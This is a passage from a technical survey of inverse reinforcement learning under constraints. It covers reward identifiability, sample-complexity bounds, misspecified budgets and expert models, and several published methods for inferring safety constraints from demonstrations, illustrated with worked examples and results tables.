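A calculation suggests a second reason, which concerns the ambiguity that arises when a budget constraint is active. Suppose one of the restricted areas covers four cells, none of them rewarded. Raising the reward of those cells would break the 1-norm bound, and shifting all rewards by a constant to compensate would only increase the norm further. The 1-norm bound therefore rules out every other reward that differs from the true one by a constant and a multiple of this area's cost. The 2-norm bound, by contrast, lets the observer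 raise the rewards of the four cells by up to 0.125 after lowering all rewards by about 0.04.

This depends on the bound being exactly right. Both bounds were exact here, since the true weights add up to 1 and their 2-norm is 1/√2. If the 1-norm allowance were 1.4, the reward of each of the four cells could rise by 0.1. An observer who doesn't know the size of the expert's reward cannot count on having such a precise bound. A 1-norm bound also suits only experts who care about a few features.

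### Learning from several experts

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 procedure looks for one reward that explains K unconstrained experts, each in a different environment, by minimising the sum of the experts' losses over rewards whose absolute values add up to at most 1. In each round, it solves the reinforcement learning problem in every environment almost optimally for the current reward. It then simulates the resulting policies, adds up the differences between the learners' and the experts' estimated occupancy measures, and takes a gradient step against that sum. It returns the average reward over all rounds, because online gradient descent theory bounds the average loss over the rounds and, since the loss is convex in the reward, the averaged reward's loss is no greater than that average.

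By the theorem, with enough data and rounds, each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the returned reward with probability at least 1 − δ. The table lists how much data and how many rounds are sufficient according to the proof, with an example for two experts, 36 states, four actions, ε̂ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9.

| Quantity | Sufficient value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per expert | 128K ln(6\|S\|\|A\|/δ) / ε̂² | about 250,000 |
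| Length of a run | ln(16K/ε̂) / ln(1/γ) | 55 |
| Rounds | 256K²/ε̂² | 102,400 |
| Simulated runs per environment and round | 128K ln(1536K²\|S\|\|A\|/(δε̂²)) / ε̂² | about 545,000 |

The example adds up to more than 100 billion simulated runs. The windy gridworld experiment used 30,000 rounds of 100 simulated runs each, or 3 million in total, so the procedure can be useful with far fewer runs than in the example.

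The transfer theorems apply directly to the output. Combined with the theorem for two experts in sufficiently different environments, this guarantees that a reward estimated from enough demonstrations will transfer with small loss, but the constants in the two results multiply. For the original and swapped buttons, with β = 1 and a random starting state, guaranteeing a transfer loss of 0.1 would take about 3 × 10⁴¹ runs from each expert.

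The 2023 procedure supplies the same kind of input, and its proof shows that the expert loses at most ε under the inferred reward. However, the transfer theorems do not cover an expert with an active budget.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute the large amount of data needed in the windy gridworld to overfitting, because a reward with a free parameter for every state-action pair can fit the noise in a small sample. They suggest using fewer features.

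### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

The procedures above infer a reward first and leave its use for later. In May 2026, Hao and colleagues proposed doing both at once when the observer already knows where the reward will be used and has data from there. Their method combines an expert's decisions in the source environment with recorded transitions from the target environment, which may come from any policy and include no rewards. The two environments share states, actions and a reward, but may differ in dynamics, discount factor and entropy weight. The method does not resolve the shaping ambiguity, because an anchor convention fixes the average reward in each state in advance.

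The source problem reduces to solving a linear equation for a value function q₁. The reward of an action is its q₁ minus the anchor's average q₁ in that state, plus the average reward fixed in advance. A modular method solves this equation first and then treats the reward as known in the target, so any error in q₁ that affects an action differently from the anchor becomes an error in the target reward. If q₁ is 0.3 too high for one action and correct for the anchor, the estimated reward for that action is also 0.3 too high. At γ = 0.9, taking the action repeatedly can inflate the estimated total discounted reward by up to 3.

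The coupled method solves the source and target equations as a single min-max problem. It uses the source residual, meaning the amount by which an estimate of q₁ fails its own equation. For a true solution q₁* this is

residual = −(I − γ₁P₁)(q₁ − q₁*)

where P₁ averages over the next state and the anchor's next action. Multiplying the residual by (I − γ₁P₁)⁻¹ gives minus the error in q₁. Near the solution, the joint problem in effect adds this correction to the target equation, so that the error cancels. What remains, to first order, is the error from estimating the two environments' dynamics with limited data, which affects both methods.

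The guarantees require that the observer's function classes contain the true solutions. The data must also cover the actions of the best target policy, including in the source, where the expert may rarely have taken them. Under these conditions, the squared error in the target action values falls at least as fast as 1/√n in the size n of each data set, for both methods but with different constants. Halving the bound on the unsquared error therefore takes 16 times as much data. Hao and colleagues caution that the coupled method need not be more accurate in every finite sample, because it solves a larger estimation problem. Their main analysis assumes that the source expert's policy is known. Estimating it adds another error, which needs a separate correction.

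They tested the method on a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. The target had 25,000 recorded episodes and altered dynamics. The table shows results for 2,500 expert episodes and the smallest target entropy weight, 0.05. "Coupled offset" starts from the modular solution and learns a correction to it. Regret is the final policy's loss, and the other columns show mean squared errors.

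| Method | Regret | Target action values | Target state values | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 0.171 | 5.41 | 83.4 | 5.63 |
| Coupled offset | 0.168 | 3.26 | 6.42 | 18.6 |
| Coupled | 0.168 | 3.17 | 6.74 | 4.76 |

Coupling reduced the error in the state values by a factor of 12 but the regret by only about 2%. Presumably most of the modular method's errors were similar for all actions in a state, so they didn't change which action was chosen. The improvement matters more for predicting outcomes than for finding a policy. The offset version had by far the least accurate rewards and still matched the best regret, because its errors for the anchor action, "no treatment", spread to every inferred reward.

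The method has no costs or budgets. Adding a budget to the target would be a modest extension, since one more multiplier could enforce it. An active budget in the source is harder to handle, because the method would recover a reward that has absorbed the source penalty and carry that penalty into the target.

### Signs of trouble

An observer who has only demonstrations cannot measure the error in the reward, but several warning signs are visible without knowing the truth:

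- The policy fits well, but the reward changes when the observer starts from different weights or uses a random half of the runs. The data then leave part of the reward open. The observer should compute the policy for each of these rewards in the new environment, because the differences matter only if those policies disagree.
- The weights end up at the edge of the allowed class. The size of the reward may then come from the bound and not from the expert. In the finite-data gridworld experiment, this happened every time.
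- The mismatch in average feature values stops shrinking as the number of runs grows. Either no allowed reward explains the expert, or the algorithm has not converged.
- A multiplier keeps rising while the learner stays over budget. There may be no policy that meets all the budgets, which a linear program can check in advance, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour did for their gridworld.
- The expert's recorded costs exceed the budget by more than chance would explain.

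The last sign takes a lot of data to establish. Suppose the budget is 0.02, as in the gridworld, and each step has a cost of 0 or 1. With 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality rules out chance at the 5% level only if the average recorded cost is above 0.059, almost three times the budget. Detecting an excess of 0.005 this way takes about 60,000 runs, although a test based on the observed spread of the costs may need fewer. Short runs can also hide a violation. At γ = 0.9, runs with T = 42 are long enough for the example with a loss of 0.1, but they leave out 1.1% of the discounted weight, so an expert could incur more than half of the 0.02 budget after the recording stops.

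## Checking what happens when the constraints or the expert model are wrong

The results so far assume that the observer knows the constraint costs, the budgets and how random the expert is. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the candidate set can exclude the true reward, often with no sign of the error in the data.

### A wrong budget

Take the one-state problem again, with β = 1, a true gap of 2 and a true cap of 0.75 on action 2. The expert plays action 2 three quarters of the time. By calculation, the observer's conclusion depends on the assumed cap as follows:

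| Assumed cap | Inferred gap |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | no gap fits |
| 0.75 | at least 1.10 |
| 0.80 | exactly 1.10 |
| None | exactly 1.10 |

An observer who assumes a cap of 0.80 believes that the expert chose to stop below it, and so makes the same mistake as an observer who does not know about the cap. The size of the error in the cap makes no difference, since even an assumed cap of 0.751 rules out the true gap of 2.

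With an assumed cap of 0.70, the expert appears to violate the constraint, so no reward explains the behaviour, but the min-max procedure still returns one. For any gap g above 0.85, the best policy within the assumed cap plays action 2 with probability 0.70, and the objective is 0.61 − 0.05g. This falls as g grows, so the procedure returns the largest gap that the reward class allows. The observer can notice this mistake because the recorded cost exceeds the assumed budget, but there is no such violation to notice when the assumed budget is too loose.

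As a precaution, an observer who is sure of the costs but not of the budgets can treat every cost as active and add non-negative multiples of all of them. This works because the budgets affect the candidate set only by determining which costs are active. In the example, it gives every gap of at least 1.10, which includes the true gap. The observer loses information if the cap was inactive. If the expert freely plays action 2 with probability 0.88, for example, the observer could conclude only that the gap is at least 2. The agent that will use the reward can safely take the expert's average cost as its budget, because the expert kept within the true budget.

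The same precaution helps with experts who leave a safety margin. Suppose the expert stays at 0.74. Even an observer who knows the exact cap would conclude that the cap is inactive and infer a gap of 1.05. The margin makes the expert only about 0.009 worse off under the true objective, so a tiny departure from optimal behaviour is enough to hide the constraint.

None of this helps an observer who has the wrong cost function. In the earlier example with three actions and a cap of 0.3 on action 2, the expert's behaviour shows only that action 2 is at least 0.47 better than action 1. An observer who believes that the cap applies to action 3 will conclude that action 2 is exactly 0.47 better, when the true difference is 1.

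### A wrong model of the expert

For an unconstrained expert, the candidate set is β log π + U. An observer who assumes β′ instead of β gets the same set multiplied by β′/β. If the true gap is 2 and β is 1, assuming β′ = 0.5 gives a gap of 1, and assuming β′ = 2 gives a gap of 4. The observer cannot detect the error from a single expert's record, because every policy that uses all actions fits some reward at every β.

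The error is harmless if the new agent uses the same wrong β′, because multiplying the reward and the entropy weight by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever the dynamics and budgets. The error matters when the reward is combined with a quantity whose scale is set separately. For example, an agent with β = 1 and the inferred gap of 1 plays action 2 with probability 0.73, whereas the expert would play it with probability 0.88. In the capped problem, an observer who assumes β′ = 2 infers a gap of at least 2.20, which excludes the true gap of 2.

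Combining two experts is riskier still. Suppose both have the location reward, but the first has β = 1, while the second has β = 2 and acts after the two buttons have swapped effects. The first heads for state 1 with log odds of 0.9 and the second with log odds of 0.45. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both must solve 0.9 + 1.8k = 0.45, which gives k = −0.25. The inferred reward is then three quarters location reward and one quarter button reward. It fits both experts' behavior perfectly, and the pair of environments passes the rank test, but the button reward comes only from the second expert's extra randomness.

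Assuming the wrong discount factor distorts the inferred reward in a way that rescaling cannot correct. An expert with γ = 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.69 five steps later. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 would infer from this indifference that the later reward is 32. An agent that uses the inferred rewards and can collect either one immediately would then value the second at 32 times the first, instead of 1.69 times.

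Experts may also play badly. If the uncapped expert with a gap of 2 plays action 2 with probability 0.95 instead of 0.88, the loss is only 0.028, but the inferred gap rises to 2.94. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved an inequality in 2024 that limits this kind of error for unconstrained experts with bounded rewards, but the limit does not hold when a budget is active. The expert who keeps the probability of action 2 at 0.74 could have a gap of 10 and lose only 0.09, and the observer would still infer a gap of 1.05.

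### Inferring constraints when the reward is known

An observer who knows the reward but not the constraint infers the constraint from the expert's behavior. In the one-state problem, an observer who knows that the gap is 2 expects action 2 with probability 0.88, sees 0.75 and concludes that something discourages the action. Liu and colleagues illustrate the usual procedure with a grid. A planner finds the shortest path to the goal, and the learner marks a part of that path that the expert avoided as forbidden. These steps repeat until the planner's path matches the expert's.

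Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this on a statistical footing. Their constraints are hard, which means that they forbid a state, an action or a feature outright. The dynamics are known and deterministic. If C is the set of forbidden things, the probability of a permitted run with total reward R is

exp(R) / Z(C)

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted runs. The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so the only way to make them more likely is to make Z(C) smaller. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible from the runs the observer expected, without forbidding any run the expert actually made.

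Taken literally, this rule forbids everything the expert did not do. Suppose the known reward predicts that an expert will take three routes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and every demonstration follows the third. Forbidding the first route raises the probability of each demonstration from 0.1 to 0.25. Also forbidding the second raises the probability to 1, although the expert may have missed that route only by chance.

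Scobee and Sastry's remedy is to add one small constraint at a time, choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability, and to stop when the fit improves by less than a threshold. After i steps, this greedy search has removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i constraints could remove. This lower bound is 75% after two steps and never falls below 63%.

In a test with 81 cells and 100 simulated demonstrations, the method found constraints of all three kinds. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely move that way anyway. Lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations led to more false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the data closely even though many of the inferred constraints were false.

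In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry first learned the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, then inferred the constraint from the new paths. The method located the obstacle but missed some of its cells and added three false ones elsewhere. This approach suits an observer who can record people before a restriction takes effect, because the reward can then be learned from behavior without the constraint.

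The method depends on having the correct reward. In the one-state problem, an observer who wrongly believes that the gap is 1 expects action 2 with probability 0.73, and so finds no sign that its probability is capped at 0.75. Every demonstration must also satisfy the constraint, because a single violation rules the constraint out.

### Learning constraints from safe data alone

Many later methods explore the environment or use recordings of unsafe behaviour to find the constraints. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents a method that learns the constraint from safe expert data only. The method requires knowing the reward but not the dynamics.

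The method first fits a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations. It then takes short stretches of an expert's run, changes the actions at random and simulates the result over 24 steps. If a changed run would earn more reward than the expert's, including what the agent could still earn afterwards, the method treats it as unsafe, because an optimal expert would have taken it if the constraint allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a run must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is globally optimal and the simulated dynamics and future values are exact.

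This argument holds only if the expert never chooses at random. An entropy-regularised expert with a gap of 2 and no cap plays the worse action 12% of the time. Switching one of those choices to action 2 would earn more reward, and nothing forbids the switch.

The learned models are not exact, so the researchers checked the simulated runs against the true constraints. In each of five simulated robot tasks, at least 92% of the runs the method labelled unsafe contained a violation. When the researchers trained policies with the learned constraints, there were 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than with the main earlier method, which learns from unsafe recordings as well as safe ones. The constraint learner used only safe data, but the policy training in this comparison used 200,000 recorded steps from policies that may have broken the constraint.

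The simulated runs would not have been enough, because a constraint learned only from them rejected every step in the comparison data in all five tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore also require the expert's own steps to be permitted and to satisfy approximate optimality conditions, which are related to the multiplier conditions used earlier. These conditions alone allowed too much in four of the five tasks.

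An appendix shows how much the method relies on the known reward. The researchers replaced it with a neural network trained to predict its values. The average number of violations per 1,000 steps rose in every task:

| Task | Known reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ant with speed limit | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant with joint limits | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 54.3 | 133.5 |
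| Walker | 74.3 | 138.0 |

A network can predict rewards well but get their slopes wrong, and the optimality conditions use the slopes. Training the network to also match the true slopes reduced the violations in all five tasks, but that requires the true reward, which the observer doesn't have.

### Using several tasks to find a shared constraint

One expert with one goal visits only a small part of the environment, so the observer cannot tell whether the unvisited parts are forbidden or just not useful for that goal. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses experts who pursue different tasks under the same constraint. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. The observer knows the reward for each task and looks for one cost function that fits all the tasks.

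Their algorithm is a game between a set of learners, one for each task, and a player that sets the cost function. Each learner maximises its task's reward under the current cost function. The other player then changes the cost function to penalise whatever the learners do more often than the experts did. Penalising a place that only one expert avoided is a poor choice for this player if experts on other tasks pass through it. The cost can be weighted differently for each task, which avoids the problem that Lindner and colleagues identified with a single shared penalty.

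Kim and colleagues tested their algorithm in a simulated maze where a four-legged robot could walk through the walls but incurred a cost for doing so. With experts for all ten tasks, the algorithm recovered the walls approximately. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then taking their average or maximum did not work either, so the improvement came from fitting all the tasks together.

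The robot was tested on the same ten tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the constraint works for a new one. A theorem shows that if a new task comes from the same distribution as the observed ones, and the observer has seen enough tasks, the learner will on average be nearly as safe as an expert and get nearly as much reward. Halving the allowed error requires four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee only holds on average, the learner could still commit serious violations in rare tasks.

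### A guaranteed safe set when the rewards are unknown

Lindner and colleagues do not need to know the rewards or the costs. They assume that every demonstrator is safe and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. A policy's total cost is then the same weighted sum of its average feature totals. If two demonstrators stay within a budget, any policy whose feature totals are a mixture of theirs does too. Every policy whose feature totals lie in the convex hull of the demonstrators' totals, the smallest convex shape containing them, is therefore safe.

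In the one-state problem, suppose one demonstrator plays action 2 with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.75. The hull contains all probabilities from 0.3 to 0.75. Playing action 2 with probability below 0.3 would be safe, but the observer cannot know this, because there could also be a cap of 0.7 on action 1. By the same reasoning, no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside the hull, there are constraints that permit all the demonstrators but forbid that policy.

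Each flat side of the hull is a linear limit on feature totals, so the observer can use these limits as costs and budgets in an ordinary constrained problem with any new reward. The limits remain valid under new dynamics as long as the features, costs and budgets stay the same.

The researchers tested this in grids with 100 cells and 20 goals, with limits on how much the agent could visit 10 of the cells. The hull gave safe policies for the original tasks, for new goals, and when moves changed from partly random to deterministic. None of the IRL versions they tried was safe, including one that knew the demonstrators' rewards. In a driving simulator, they learned constraints from cars turning left and right at a junction and used them for a car going straight on. The policies were again safe, but reaching high rewards took about 200 demonstrations. When the safe set was small, the optimiser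 sometimes found no permitted policy, so the car stood still in front of the junction and received no reward.

Kim and colleagues object that the learner can only repeat mixtures of what the demonstrators did, and so may do very badly on a new task. They are right about the original environment when the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, because the best point in the convex hull of the demonstrations is then a corner, which is itself one of the demonstrations. In the grids, choosing the best demonstrated policy worked exactly as well as using the hull until the dynamics changed. That policy then became unsafe, while the hull's policies stayed safe.

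Getting close to the best safe policy can take many demonstrators. Lindner and colleagues give a bound that assumes the demonstrators are exactly optimal and their rewards come from the same distribution as the new ones. If the true safe set has 100 corners, about 15,200 demonstrators are enough to keep the chance of any loss at or below 5%. The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features.

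The guarantee also weakens when the observer has to estimate the feature totals from recorded runs. With three costs between 0 and 1 and 200 demonstrators, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 47,000 runs from each to keep the learner within 0.01 of every budget with 95% confidence. (The paper's formula has 1 − γ where its proof needs the square, so this figure is a recalculation.)

### Separating the reward from the constraint

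Other methods try to recover both the reward and the constraint from the same demonstrations. They have to restrict the reward, because behaviour alone doesn't determine how much of it is due to the reward and how much to the constraint. For example, the capped expert's odds of 3 to 1 fit a reward gap of 1.10 with no cap, a gap of 2 with a cap, or a gap of 2 with no cap if β = 1.82.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) first infers a single reward that explains the demonstrations, then splits it into a task reward and a remainder. The task reward may use only a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to the goal, and is chosen to make its policy as close as possible to the expert's. The method treats the remainder as the constraint and combines it with the reward for a new task.

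In one test, a simulated robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and was then tested on other objects as well. It succeeded in up to 89.1% of cases, while several of the five other methods did much worse with the new objects, even though most of them were given the task reward in advance. A real robot arm trained with a bar also carried a T-shaped object.

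Jang and colleagues give no theorem about when the split is correct, and it is easy to construct a case where it fails. If the only task feature in the one-state problem is action 2, the task reward can explain the expert's behaviour completely, so the method assigns the whole gap of 1.10 to the task and finds no constraint. As with the rank test, the observer needs task features that cannot reproduce the constraint's cost. This condition plausibly held in the tray experiment, because the task features described positions and the constraint concerned an angle.

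*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, May 2026) considers a group of experts who have different preferences but share the same hard constraints. The observer knows the dynamics, the features and the number of types of expert, but not which type each expert belongs to. The algorithm repeatedly estimates the probability that each run came from each type, updates each type's reward weights, and then forbids unvisited states one at a time for as long as this makes the data sufficiently more likely. The last step is Scobee and Sastry's search with several rewards instead of one.

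The test used a small grid with ten runs from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. Water was off limits to both. The algorithm identified the water cells and the two preferences, but it also banned some ordinary cells that neither expert had visited. The negative reward weights it found for water provide little information, because once the algorithm has banned all the water, no permitted run crosses it and the likelihood no longer depends on those weights.

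Shah and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.027 for the constraints, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume a single type of expert. Allowing for several types explains little of this improvement. Over 50 random data sets, their algorithm had an error of 0.0267 when restricted to one type and 0.0233 with two, a difference smaller than the variation between data sets.

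### Whether an inferred constraint transfers

The methods differ in what they assume about the reward and in how far the researchers tested them outside the original setting:

| Method | Reward | Inferred constraint | Tested under new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | known | banned states, actions and features | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | known | neural network | no new tasks or dynamics |
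| Kim and colleagues | known for each task | one shared cost function | no new tasks |
| Lindner and colleagues | unknown | limits on feature totals | new tasks and new dynamics |
| Jang and colleagues | unknown, with chosen features | penalty left over from the task reward | new objects and walls |
| Shah and colleagues | unknown, with known features | banned states | no |

New dynamics cause problems for inferred costs for the same reason they do for inferred rewards. A shaping change adds the same amount to every policy's total cost, so if the budget rises by that amount, the constraint permits the same policies. Behaviour under one set of dynamics can therefore identify a cost function only up to shaping, even if the observer knows every reward.

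Kim and colleagues state a lemma that seems to contradict this. Under the lemma, the cost function is unique up to scale if the observer has as many suitably different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs and all of them use the whole budget. In the proof, they look for vectors perpendicular to all differences between the experts' occupancy measures. But in the discounted problem, every shaping change is perpendicular to those differences, so more experts under the same dynamics cannot remove the ambiguity.

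In the two-button example, an inferred constraint can permit the right policies in the original environment and still fail when the dynamics change. The true constraint lets an agent that starts in state 0 spend at most half of its discounted time in state 1. Assigning a cost of 0.9 to each press of "switch" in state 0 or "stay" in state 1, with the same budget of 0.5, permits exactly the same policies. After the buttons swap effects, an agent with the location reward presses the button that leads to state 1 with probability 0.71 at each step. Those presses, "stay" in state 0 and "switch" in state 1, have no inferred cost. The agent's total inferred cost is therefore only 0.26, within the budget, but it spends 0.64 of its discounted time in state 1 and breaks the true limit.

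The observer can avoid this with the same remedies as for rewards. One is to allow only costs that depend on the state, if there is good reason to think the real limit does. The other is to watch experts who are held back by the same limit under different dynamics. After the swap, an expert at the limit would spend half the time in state 1, which comes to 0.4 under the button cost. If the button cost were the real one, an expert who wanted strongly enough to be in state 1 would have no reason to stop at half.
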